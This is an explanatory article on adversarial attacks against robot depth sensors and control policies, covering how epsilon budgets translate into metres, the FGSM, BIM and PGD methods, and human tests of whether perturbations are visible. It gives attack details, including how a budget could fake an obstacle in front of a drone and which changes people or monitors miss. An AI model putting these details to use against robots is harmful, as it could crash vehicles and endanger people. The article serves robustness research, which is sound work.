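# Perturbation budgets and visibility in adversarial attacks on depth sensors

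## What a depth image is and what epsilon measures

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, computed to make the model's output wrong. When a robot steers by a depth sensor, the input is a set of distances, and a successful attack makes the robot turn, speed up or stop when it should not. Researchers first studied such attacks on photographs, where they limit the change to each pixel with a number called epsilon (ε) and usually justify the limit by saying that nobody could see the difference. Researchers working on robots adopted both the number and the justification. But in a depth image, epsilon limits a change in distance rather than brightness, and how large a distance it allows depends on how an engineer scaled the image.

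The drone study *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) describes an epsilon of 1/255 as typical for an attack that is "visually undetectable". Its depth images span 100 m, so a change of 1/255 corresponds to 39 cm of distance, even if it can't be seen in the image.

### From the sensor to the steering command

Each pixel in a depth image holds a distance instead of a colour. Some sensors obtain the distance by triangulation. A stereo camera photographs the scene through two lenses a known distance apart, matches the same point in both pictures, and computes where the two lines of sight cross. The matching needs visible detail, and *A Survey on RGB-D Datasets* (2022) lists surfaces without texture as a limitation. A structured-light sensor has a projector in place of the second lens. It projects a known infrared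 pattern onto the scene and triangulates from how the pattern deforms. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts its accurate range at 0.5 to 4 m and adds that it works poorly in bright light.

Other sensors measure distance from the travel time of light. A time-of-flight camera sends out modulated infrared light and computes distance from the phase shift of the reflection. A LiDAR scans the scene with a laser and, in the common pulsed design, times each pulse. If a pulse returns after a time t, the surface is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A pulse therefore returns from a wall 10 m away after 67 nanoseconds, and moving the wall by one centimetre changes that time by 67 picoseconds. Light that bounces off several surfaces before returning gives a false distance, and *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2025) describes this multipath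 interference as a long-standing obstacle to time-of-flight cameras in cluttered rooms.

A LiDAR produces a list of points in space, which software must turn into an image. Hickling and colleagues compute each point's distance from the drone, project the points onto a flat grid and fill the gaps by interpolation, so their pixels hold the distance along the line of sight. Many depth cameras instead output the distance straight ahead, which differs considerably towards the edge of a wide image. At 43° off centre, a surface 2 m ahead of the lens is about 2.7 m away along the line of sight.

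The control policy is the model that turns sensor readings into motion commands. Hickling and colleagues' policy takes five successive depth images and the bearing and distance to the goal, and returns a forward speed and a yaw rate (how fast the drone turns about its vertical axis). *SIGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) navigates by colour images and uses depth only in a separate safety module. The module takes the middle fifth of each depth image, divides it into 16 blocks and keeps only the nearest distance in each. A small network then estimates the probability of a collision from those 16 distances and the planned velocity, and the module corrects the velocity when the estimate exceeds 0.5.

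### How a distance becomes a pixel value

Depth cameras commonly output each distance as a 16-bit whole number of millimetres, so one step is 1 mm and the largest value, 65,535, is about 65.5 m. Zero usually means that the sensor got no reading at that pixel.

Software converts the distances to 8-bit grey, which has 256 values, for display and sometimes for storage. *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022) describes a convention in which brighter grey means farther away. One pixel level is then 1/255 of full scale. If full scale is 10 m, surfaces less than about 4 cm apart can get the same grey, so millimetre detail is lost.

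Neural networks usually take numbers between 0 and 1, so the designer picks a depth range, the distance that corresponds to 1, and divides every measurement by it. Yan and colleagues use 3 m. Hickling and colleagues use 100 m, which they chose because it exceeded any distance the simulated sensor could measure. If the network takes these numbers at full precision, they can change by less than 1/255, and using that unit is a convention carried over from 8-bit images, where it is the smallest step.

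The last common encoding is inverse depth, which stores one divided by the distance. It suits stereo cameras because the offset of a point between the two images is proportional to its inverse depth. Most of the scale covers nearby objects. If 0.5 m maps to 1, then 1 m maps to 0.5, and everything beyond 5 m falls in the bottom tenth.

### Epsilon and the three standard attacks

Call the clean image x and the change δ, with one entry per pixel. The maximum norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring signs:

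‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

An attack with budget ε keeps ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel's value changes by more than ε in either direction. The norm does not depend on how many pixels change, so an attack that shifts one pixel by ε has the same size as an attack that shifts all of them by ε.

Interpreting epsilon also requires knowing the scale of the input. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel values from 0 to 255, so its ε of 16 is 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrates its attack with an ε of 0.007, which it equates with the smallest 8-bit step after the network converts pixels to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be 0.0039.

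The attack in question is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L rises as each pixel value rises. Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. The attack uses the gradient's sign because the norm caps the change to each pixel separately. For a small δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of δᵢ times gᵢ over all pixels, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. Moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss maximizes this sum, which then equals ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|.

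Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. For a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the output moves by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed. The drone policy of Hickling and colleagues takes 163,840 depth values as input. In a linear model of that size, moving every value by 1/255 would shift the output as much as moving about 640 average pixels from one end of the scale to the other. A real policy is not linear, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

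FGSM takes a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The step size is α. If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, Clip reduces the change to ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), replaces BIM's clip with a projection onto the allowed set. The two operations are identical under the maximum norm. In practice, PGD adds a random starting point inside the budget, often with several restarts. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still uses PGD as its main attack.

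### Step size against total budget

When the change is clipped, ε limits the total change to each pixel and α sets the step size. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of attacks on the camera images of driving planners, uses ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 iterations, and clips the change after every step. A pixel can reach its limit in four steps, and the other sixteen let the attack reverse the pixel's direction if its gradient changes sign.

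Without the clip, the total change can exceed ε. After N steps a pixel can have moved by as much as Nα, which with these settings is 40/255, five times the stated budget. It moves that far only if every step has the same sign, and it will often move less because steps in opposite directions cancel. If the sign were random at each step, 20 steps would typically move the pixel about 4.5 step lengths from its start (the square root of 20). Finding the actual change in a given attack requires measuring the finished image.

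The distinction between step size and budget matters because papers use different symbols for them. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, uses ε for the step size and ξ for the clipping limit in its BIM equation. Hickling and colleagues print BIM as a repeated FGSM step of size ε, with no clip in the equation or the pseudocode, and run up to 20 iterations. Their code may still clip, but as printed, their ε is a step size, and 20 steps of 1/255 could move a pixel by 20/255. In the original schedule, Kurakin and colleagues move each pixel one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget in levels. A budget of 16 levels therefore gets 20 steps, while a budget of one level gets a single step.

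### From epsilon to metres

With linear encoding the conversion takes one line. If D is the depth range, a pixel at distance d holds the value v = d/D. An attack changes v by at most ε, so the distance it encodes changes by at most

Δd = ε·D

The possible shift in depth does not depend on the true distance d. The depths recorded for a chair at 1 m and a wall at 50 m can shift by the same amount, and only the designer's choice of D determines that amount.

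| Depth range | Total change of 1/255 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m (Yan and colleagues) | 1.2 cm | 9.4 cm | 24 cm |
| 10 m | 3.9 cm | 31 cm | 78 cm |
| 65.5 m (full 16-bit millimetre scale) | 26 cm | 2.1 m | 5.1 m |
| 100 m (Hickling and colleagues) | 39 cm | 3.1 m | 7.8 m |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 33 although epsilon is the same. The goals in the drone simulation were about 20 m from the start. If Hickling and colleagues had normalised to 25 m, every epsilon in their study would have corresponded to a quarter of the distance, even with the same scene and sensor.

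An attack can move neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so a flat wall can acquire relief of up to 2ε·D, or 78 cm over a 100 m range at ε = 1/255. If a camera marks missing readings with zero, adding the same ε to one of those pixels turns it into a surface about a centimetre from the lens over a 3 m range. A system that treats zero as a special value will then process the pixel as a real obstacle.

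Inverse depth behaves differently. Let z be the nearest distance the image can represent and store v = z/d, so that the value runs from 1 at z down towards 0 far away. Then d = z/v, and a small change in v changes the distance by approximately

Δd ≈ ε·d²/z

The shift grows with the square of the distance, as does a stereo camera's own error. With z = 0.5 m and ε = 1/255, the attack can move a surface by 0.8 cm at 1 m and by about 7 cm at 3 m. At 10 m the approximation gives 78 cm, and the exact calculation gives 85 cm away from the sensor or 73 cm towards it, because equal steps in v are not equal steps in distance. Under this encoding, an attacker can therefore distort the far end of a corridor much more than they can make a nearby obstacle look farther off.

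### Attacks on colour images

The conversion holds only when the attacker changes the depth values directly, for instance by altering the data between the sensor and the policy. Attacks through the scene or the sensor's light have their own physical limits. Some robots have no depth sensor and use a network to estimate distance from a colour image. In an attack on such a system, epsilon limits the change in colour, and the resulting error in metres depends on how the network responds.

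Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) measured that response in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*. They chose a false depth map, such as the same street with everything 10% closer, and searched for a colour change that made the network predict it, with the maximum change set between 0.002 and 0.02. At 0.02, the predictions came within about half a per cent of the target, so with the 10% target a car predicted at 20 m would move roughly 2 m closer. The same 0.02 applied directly to a depth image would move the car by 2 m if the image covered a 100 m range. If the image covered 3 m, the shift would be 6 cm, and the car would register only if it were within that range. Most of the 10% shift remained even when the colour limit was cut to 0.002, where the predictions still came within about 3% of the target.

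If a camera records both colour and depth, an attacker can alter either image. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, attacked a mapping system that finds landmarks in the colour image, places them in space with the depth image and computes its own position from them. They attacked the colour images with ε from 0.005 to 0.30. In one recording of a room, the system lost track in three quarters of the frames at ε = 0.05, while in a recording of a desk it never lost track at any setting. When they attacked the depth images, with or without the colour images, the system could not compute any positions. This suggests that depth is the more fragile input here, but they report neither an ε nor a distance for the depth attack, so readers cannot tell whether it changed the recorded distances by centimetres or by metres.

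### Four meanings of "noticeable"

Authors may use different tests to call an attack unnoticeable. The simplest is that the attack changes pixel values by only a few levels. A second is that a person looking at the image fails to spot the attack. A third is that the change stays within the sensor's normal error, which is the difference between measured and true distance when nobody is attacking. Where software monitors the robot, a fourth test is that the software raises no alarm.

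A shift of one pixel level over a 100 m range, or about 39 cm, passes the first test by definition. Whether a person sees it depends on the display, since a rainbow palette can separate two distances that look alike in grey. Whether it stands out from the sensor's own error depends on that instrument's accuracy at that distance. A monitoring program might miss the shift in a single image but catch it by comparing consecutive frames, or by checking whether the drone's commands still fit the obstacles ahead.

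## The case for a budget of a few pixel levels

A limit in pixel levels is the easiest of the four tests to apply. A program can check it by subtracting one image from another, without a person, a sensor specification or a monitor. The usual limits come from research on photographs, and some of the reasons researchers gave for them do not apply to distances.

### Where 1/255 and 8/255 came from

The original argument for 1/255 was about storage. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of full scale. They therefore expected a classifier to give the same answer for two images that differ by less than ε at every pixel, where ε is small enough for the sensor or storage to discard. They called the change in their main example imperceptible, but they did not derive the number from human eyesight.

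Even in this early work, the budget depended on what a pixel value stood for, and some budgets were much larger. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they set ε to 0.25, or about 64 levels, and one of their networks then misread 89.4% of the altered digits. They argued that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with a change of a quarter of the scale, and that people read such digits without difficulty.

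In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM, previously used on classifiers, to control policies. They trained policies to play four Atari games from greyscale screens and altered the screens at test time. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of a pixel level, so the change disappears when software converts the altered screen to 8 bits. An attacker would have to alter the full-precision numbers that the network takes as input, after any such conversion.

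Those policies no longer apply, but rounding still matters for depth because a depth image usually has finer steps than a screen. Over a 10 m range, an ε of 0.001 is 1 cm, or ten steps of a 16-bit image in millimetres. Ordinary depth storage can therefore preserve an attack that 8-bit rounding would erase.

The figure of 8/255 probably goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who in 2017 attacked image classifiers with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. The classifiers were for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels wide. *Off the Rails* (2026) uses the same budget and step size on driving cameras. The figure may have lasted simply because keeping it makes new defences easier to compare with older ones.

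### What a fixed limit makes possible

If every attack in an experiment has the same limit, differences in damage must come from something other than the permitted size. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten attacks on a simulated four-legged robot, all with an ε of 0.125. The robot's policy takes 34 readings of its body and joints. On flat ground, random noise lowered the average reward from 0.975 to 0.967 and caused no falls in ten runs. FGSM lowered it to 0.932, also without falls. The paper's own attack, AGMR, learns which readings matter most to the policy and changes those more than the rest. It lowered the reward to 0.623 and caused four falls.

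The gap between random noise and AGMR is large enough to trust, but the order of the strongest attacks is less certain. DI²-FGSM, which computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of the input, also caused four falls and lowered the reward to 0.777. Rewards varied too much over ten runs to distinguish its effect from AGMR's with confidence.

An attack may use less than its full budget. AGMR multiplies ε by a weight for each reading, and under the published formula that weight always lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. No reading then moves by more than 0.091, although the stated budget is 0.125. If the code follows the formula, AGMR did more damage than its rivals while making smaller changes, and comparing the attacks at the same ε understates its advantage.

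A fixed limit also lets researchers compare defences on the same test. On the MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, and its error on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise added, under the same limit, the error stayed at 86% or higher. Without the shared limit, a reader could not tell whether the first defence was better or had been tested against a weaker attack.

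A policy that withstands the worst change within ε will also withstand any ordinary sensor noise that stays within ε at every pixel, because an attacker could have chosen that same change. This applies to depth sensors as much as to cameras. But the worst change is hard to find, and an attack only searches for it, so a failed search does not prove that the policy is safe.

Finally, the test is easy to run and repeat. Anyone with the saved inputs can check that an attack stayed within the limit, regardless of their screen or eyesight. That makes large comparisons practical. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of behaviour cloning policy, which learn to control a robot arm by imitating human demonstrations. They tested each on three simulated tasks, with 150 runs per task both with and without the attack.

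In this attack, the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every camera image. Starting from a pattern of zeros, the attacker adds it to the images in the demonstration data, sums the gradients of the policy's training loss, moves each pixel of the pattern one step in the direction of the summed gradient's sign, and clips the result to ±ε. After many rounds, the pattern can be used without further calculation while the robot is moving. A single pattern for all images usually does less damage than a change computed separately for each image, so results for the two kinds of attack are not comparable even at equal ε.

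With ε at 16/256, the success rates changed as follows:

| Policy type | Lift a cube | Move a can to a bin | Fit a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning (image straight to action) | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM (adds memory of earlier images) | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning (scores candidate actions) | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
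| Diffusion policy (refines a random action in steps) | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET (transformer with a learned set of action codes) | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Implicit behaviour cloning looks robust at lifting the cube, but its results on the two harder tasks are uninformative because it could hardly do them before the attack. The diffusion policy and VQ-BET could still sometimes lift the cube, but their success under attack varied by about 35 percentage points between training seeds, which is too much to rank them. On the two harder tasks, every policy that had worked before the attack failed almost completely.

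Kalra and colleagues then held ε constant and varied the attacker. Random noise left the diffusion policy with at least 96% success on every task but cut LSTM-GMM's success at lifting to 41%. When the attacker computed the pattern on a separately trained copy of the diffusion policy, the attacked policy still lifted the cube in 97% of runs but never moved the can. An attacker's knowledge can thus matter a great deal on one task and hardly at all on another, and an experiment could not show this if the size of the attack also varied.

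### How recent robotics studies set the limit

Two more studies show that the practice has spread well beyond images. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) present STAR, a method related to AGMR that also tries to push the robot into a wider variety of states. They tested it on two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal.

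Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers trained to pursue a goal while obeying safety rules. Their attacker has no access to the controller's parameters and starts from 20 recordings of safe behaviour. The attacker uses these recordings, and practice in a copy of the task, to build a model of how the readings change, a score for how much a situation differs from the recordings, and a substitute policy. The attacker then uses PGD to find a change to the readings that would lead the substitute into a high-scoring situation, and feeds the changed readings to the real controller.

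| Study | Input | Norm | Values of ε | Reason given | Visibility tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | Images from two cameras | Maximum | 16/256; sweep from 0 to 32/256 | Taken from earlier attack research | Example pictures, no observers |
| Zhang and colleagues (AGMR) | 34 body and joint readings | Maximum | 0.125; also a sweep | Same value for all methods, for fairness | No |
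| Zhang and colleagues (STAR) | 34 body and joint readings | Maximum | 0.025 (Aliengo), 0.1 (ANYmal); also a sweep | Same value for all methods on each robot | No |
| Fan and colleagues, simulation | Simulated sensor readings | Maximum | 0.01 to 0.20 in four tasks; 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving task | Set separately for each environment | No |
| Fan and colleagues, real robot | Camera image compressed to 128 numbers, plus speed and yaw rate | Maximum | 0.1 and 0.2 | Follows the simulated set-up | No |

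Giving every attack the same ε makes the comparison fair, but it does not explain why ε should be 0.125 rather than 0.05 or 0.3. Borrowing 16/256 from earlier research makes results easier to compare, but the choice then depends on whatever justification that research gave. Kalra and colleagues show altered images at three budgets and describe the pattern as barely perceptible at the low end and more visible as ε grows, so readers can check that description against the images.

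Repeatability also depends on accurate reporting. Aliengo has an ε of 0.025 and ANYmal 0.1 in the STAR results, but the values are reversed in the account of the defence experiment. This is probably a slip, but anyone repeating the defence experiment has to guess which robot faced the stronger attack.

An attack's visibility depends on the norm as much as on the size of the budget. Huang and colleagues compared the maximum norm with the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes and lets the attacker concentrate them. They set the L1 budget to ε times the number of input values, which equals the total change available under the maximum norm. Their policies took four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so an ε of 0.001 allowed a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. On *Pong*, the best L1 attack added a false ball. These concentrated attacks did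 the most damage for a given ε, but their changes are easy to see.

A budget of "one pixel level" is small only if the limit applies to each pixel separately. For the drone policy of Hickling and colleagues, the same conversion at an ε of 1/255 would let an attacker change about 640 values by the full depth range. That is a patch of roughly 11 by 11 pixels in each of the five images, which the attacker could turn into an obstacle directly in front of the drone.

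### Where a pixel level has no visual meaning

The main objection to the convention is that its numbers suit 8-bit images, and many robots steer by other kinds of data. A screen can display a difference of one grey level, so a person could in principle look for it, but a joint angle has no such display.

A single limit has odd effects in the STAR study, whose 34 readings include height in metres, angles in radians, and speeds in metres or radians per second. If the limit applies in those units, an ε of 0.1 allows an error of 10 cm in body height, 5.7° at every joint and 0.1 m/s in forward speed. The robot starts each run 0.5 m above the ground and moves at almost 4 m/s, so the height error is about a fifth of the true value and the speed error about a fortieth. Dividing each reading by its usual spread before applying the limit would treat the readings more evenly, but the limit would still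 be unrelated to what anyone could see.

Zhang and colleagues note that, for physical readings, researchers often prefer the L2 norm, which limits the square root of the summed squares. This still mixes units, because the sum adds squared metres to squared radians. In both the AGMR and the STAR study, they write that a smaller ε makes the attack less perceptible. A smaller change is harder for any observer to notice, but they do not say who or what the observer is, and for joint readings the most likely one is a monitoring program.

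Fan and colleagues are more careful about units. They apply ε to the raw readings and state that budgets are therefore specific to each environment, so 0.007 in their driving task cannot be compared with 0.20 in another. In their test on a real wheeled robot, a neural network first compresses the camera image into 128 numbers, and the attack changes those numbers along with the measured speed and yaw rate. At an ε of 0.1, the attack drove the robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs, while random noise with the same limit did so in none of five. The comparison with noise is sound, but the attack leaves the camera image untouched. A person watching the image would see nothing wrong however large ε was, so requiring the attack to be invisible would not limit the attacker.

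Depth data has something in common with both pictures and joint readings. A person can look at a depth image, and a designer can convert ε into metres. The objection is therefore narrower for depth, where ε has a clear meaning but the argument for 1/255 in particular no longer holds.

The storage argument of Goodfellow and colleagues gives a different ε for depth images. For a camera with 1 mm steps and a 10 m range, the matching ε is 1/10,000, about 39 times smaller than 1/255. The argument would give 1/255 only if the robot stored its depth images in 8 bits. It is also based on the smallest difference that storage preserves, and a real sensor's error may be much larger.

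None of the studies in the table alters a depth image, so they offer no tested alternative. Gkeka and colleagues altered depth images but did not report an ε for them. Other attacks on depth have no ε. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) put a scratched glass cover over one of the two cameras in an Intel RealSense stereo unit, which then measured a dense false surface much closer than the real one. The experiment added nothing to the pixel values, and it isn't obvious how a limit in pixel levels could describe the strength of a scratch.

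### Testing a range of budgets

Supporters of the convention can accept all of this and reply that a study does not need to justify any single value of ε if it tests many. A reader can then convert each budget into metres or radians and look up the damage at whatever size they consider realistic. For example, a reader who thinks 8/255 is too large can use the result at 2/255.

Results from Fan and colleagues show that an attack tested at only one ε can look nearly harmless or severe, depending on the value chosen. In one of their tasks, a simulated car must stay in a corridor and under a speed limit, and they count how many of 300 steps break a rule. The average was 0.1 without an attack, 1.9 at an ε of 0.05, 58.5 at 0.10 and 256.6 at 0.20.

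The ranking of attacks also changed with the budget. At 0.05, random noise did more damage than the paper's attack on both the car task and a similar drone task, and at 0.10 it still did more on the drone task. At 0.20, the attack did more damage than noise on both tasks. A different training method produced slower, more cautious controllers for the car. These broke no rules under attack at 0.10 or below, so a study that stopped there would have found no weakness in them, but at 0.20 they broke rules in 29 to 68 steps per run.

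A sweep of ε values can also show which goals an attacker cannot achieve. Wong and colleagues altered colour images to change a network's depth predictions. They could make a street scene appear about 5% closer with an ε of only 0.002, while making it appear 30% closer required an ε of 0.02. Even at 0.02, they could not make the network predict the scene upside down. The prediction still missed the target by about 15%, apparently because the network had learned to predict near surfaces at the bottom of an image.

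In other cases, whether the limit is 8 or 16 levels hardly matters, because the policy already fails near the bottom of the tested range. Kalra and colleagues repeatedly doubled ε up to 32/256 on the cube-lifting task, and most policy types lost much of their success at small budgets. Only implicit behaviour cloning held up well throughout. They ran this sweep only on their easiest task, but the harder tasks leave less room for error, so policies would probably fail at least as early there.

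The reply depends on choosing sensibly what to measure and where to start. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, Fan and colleagues found that the total number of violations rose up to an ε of 0.05 and was lower at 0.10. The total fell because more runs were ending early (94% at 0.20 against 4% at 0.01), which left the drone fewer steps in which to break a rule. Violations per step kept rising, so the total alone would make large attacks look safer than moderate ones.

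For depth images, the bigger problem is the smallest budget tested. If a researcher copies the usual range of 1 to 32 pixel levels, the shifts run from 1.2 to 38 cm over a 3 m depth range, but from 39 cm to 12.5 m over a 100 m range. The 100 m study would not test errors of 5 or 10 cm, which might be enough to make a drone clip a doorway. Choosing the steps in centimetres and then converting them to ε would avoid this gap and let readers compare robots whose designers picked different depth ranges.

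After a sweep, someone must still decide whether to approve the robot. The cautious car controllers were safe at 0.10 and unsafe at 0.20. Whether they are safe enough depends on whether an attacker could change the readings by 0.20 before a person or a program noticed, which the curve does not show.

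## The case for testing visibility on human observers

The direct way to check a claim that an attack is invisible is to show it to people. Wong and colleagues capped their changes to colour images at 0.02, but wrote that a norm indicates little about visibility and that the "real test" is whether a person can spot the difference. Few researchers ran that test while the usual budgets were becoming standard. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm, meaning the maximum norm or a related norm. Half of the 27 chose the norm because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that it matched human vision, and the rest gave no justification.

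### What people notice at a given epsilon

Three studies show how much the answers vary. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people pairs of images, mostly street scenes, and asked whether the images in each pair were the same. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that take both images and text.

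| Study | Budget | Images per person | Attacked images noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 1/255 | 50, of which 40 attacked | Very few |
| Redgrave and Czajka | 4/255 | Same set | More than half |
| Redgrave and Czajka | 8/255 | Same set | Over 80% |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.02 (about 5/255) | 40 pairs, of which 20 attacked | 1 in 20 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 8/255 | 50, of which 25 attacked | 27.4% |
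| M-Attack-V2 | 16/255 | 50, of which 25 attacked | 42% |

Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed most of the altered bird pictures at 4/255, but Wong and colleagues' participants noticed hardly any of the altered scenes at 5/255, even though they had the original for comparison. Training may explain part of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants a heavily altered example, and each participant then saw every bird picture five times, once clean and once at each of four budgets. Noise is also harder to see in a picture of a busy street than in one of a bird against a plain sky.

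Detection rates should also be reported with false-alarm rates, because a person who calls every image altered will catch every attack. When the M-Attack-V2 budget fell from 16 to 8 levels, participants also became worse at recognising clean images, so some of the 27.4% were probably guesses. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for running such tests, addresses this by having every participant rate both real and attacked images. Participants use a five-point confidence scale instead of answering yes or no, and six attention checks identify those who click through without looking.

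Visibility also varies between attacks with the same budget. In a second M-Attack-V2 test, ten people each saw 40 images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 had been attacked at ε = 16/255, ten by each of four methods. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images but only about 30% of the M-Attack-V2 images. A reader who knows only that ε was 16/255 therefore cannot tell whether people would usually notice the attack.

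### Why pixel norms predict visibility poorly

Sen and colleagues tested the norms themselves. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. The analysis kept only the 42 of 68 participants who responded at about the right moment in all four trials that included an obvious sudden change.

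The strength at which a person first notices a change is the just-noticeable difference. If the maximum norm matched human vision, every change to a given photograph would become noticeable at the same number of levels. The medians were far apart:

| Photograph | What changed | Median level at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | Square of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
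| Cat | Red value of 288 scattered pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red value of 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Square of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | Whole image, every value towards mid-grey | 9.5 |
| Panda | Whole image, FGSM pattern | About 4 |

The FGSM figure comes from dividing the total change that Sen and colleagues report by the number of values in the image.

The most informative comparison is between the two sets of red pixels on the cat. Both changes affect 288 values by equal amounts, so every pixel norm gives them the same size at the same level. People still noticed the change around the eyes much earlier, so no pixel norm can exactly match what people see. On the panda, people noticed a changed square sooner than a change to the whole picture, and Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made it easier to notice.

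The experiment probably overstates how sensitive people are in practice, because participants could always return to the original image, while an operator watching a robot's camera has no original to check. Three photographs are also a small sample, although they were enough to refute a rule that should hold for all images.

Other experiments point the same way. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the altered images closest to a source image. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the L1 norm's. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changed the colours or textures of photographs and asked people to choose between the altered image and the original, so a share near 50% means they had no preference. When the attack had a looser limit, the share choosing the altered image fell from 49.7% to 33.2%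 with BIM noise, but only from 47.6% to 43.7% with the colour attack.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives a simpler example. People hardly notice when an image is shifted or rotated slightly, but the norm of the change is large. The mismatch is even greater for depth images. If a depth image moves sideways by one pixel, a pixel on the outline of a chair at 1 m can switch to the wall behind it at 5 m. The pixel's depth value then changes by 4 m, although the picture looks the same.

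### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Researchers who want a better measure than a norm, without recruiting people, often use the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares two images through a small window that slides across both and multiplies three terms:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the images. The constants C prevent division by zero. The three terms compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical images score 1.

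SSIM did not match the human judgements that Sen and colleagues collected. Different kinds of change produced quite different SSIM scores, even when people found each change just noticeable. Engineers designed SSIM to measure quality lost in compression, and attacks change images in other ways.

SSIM can also rate the more dangerous of two changes to a depth image as the smaller one. For example, a perfectly flat wall 2 m away might be displayed on a grey scale that covers 0 to 5 m. If the whole wall moves back by 39 cm, the contrast and pattern terms stay at 1 and the score inside the wall is about 0.98. If half of its pixels instead move 8 cm forward and half move 8 cm back, the contrast term falls and the score is about 0.79. Both figures use the standard constants for 8-bit images. A person might also think the rough wall looks more altered, but the wall that moved 39 cm could be the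 greater hazard to a drone.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs two images through a neural network trained on photographs, compares the activations at several layers, and combines the differences into one distance. Early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to larger shapes, so the distance reflects more than differences between individual pixels.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared LPIPS with human detection of seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS tracked human judgement better than the L2 norm did. This strongly supports using LPIPS to summarise how visible a type of attack is, but it is weaker evidence about any single image.

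The result seems to conflict with that of Sen and colleagues, who also tried distances between network activations and rejected them. However, they used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the classifier that their FGSM and PGD images were designed to fool. When people first noticed a change to the macaw, the median distance was 13.6 for PGD but 1.8 for scattered red dots. The attack had exaggerated the distance by pushing that network's activations as far as possible. A perceptual distance is therefore unreliable when the attacker has targeted the network used to compute it, and using an unrelated network should reduce the problem.

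Neither comparison included depth images. A network trained on photographs has learned about shadows, fur and painted surfaces, none of which appear in a depth image, so the correlation of 0.94 may not hold there.

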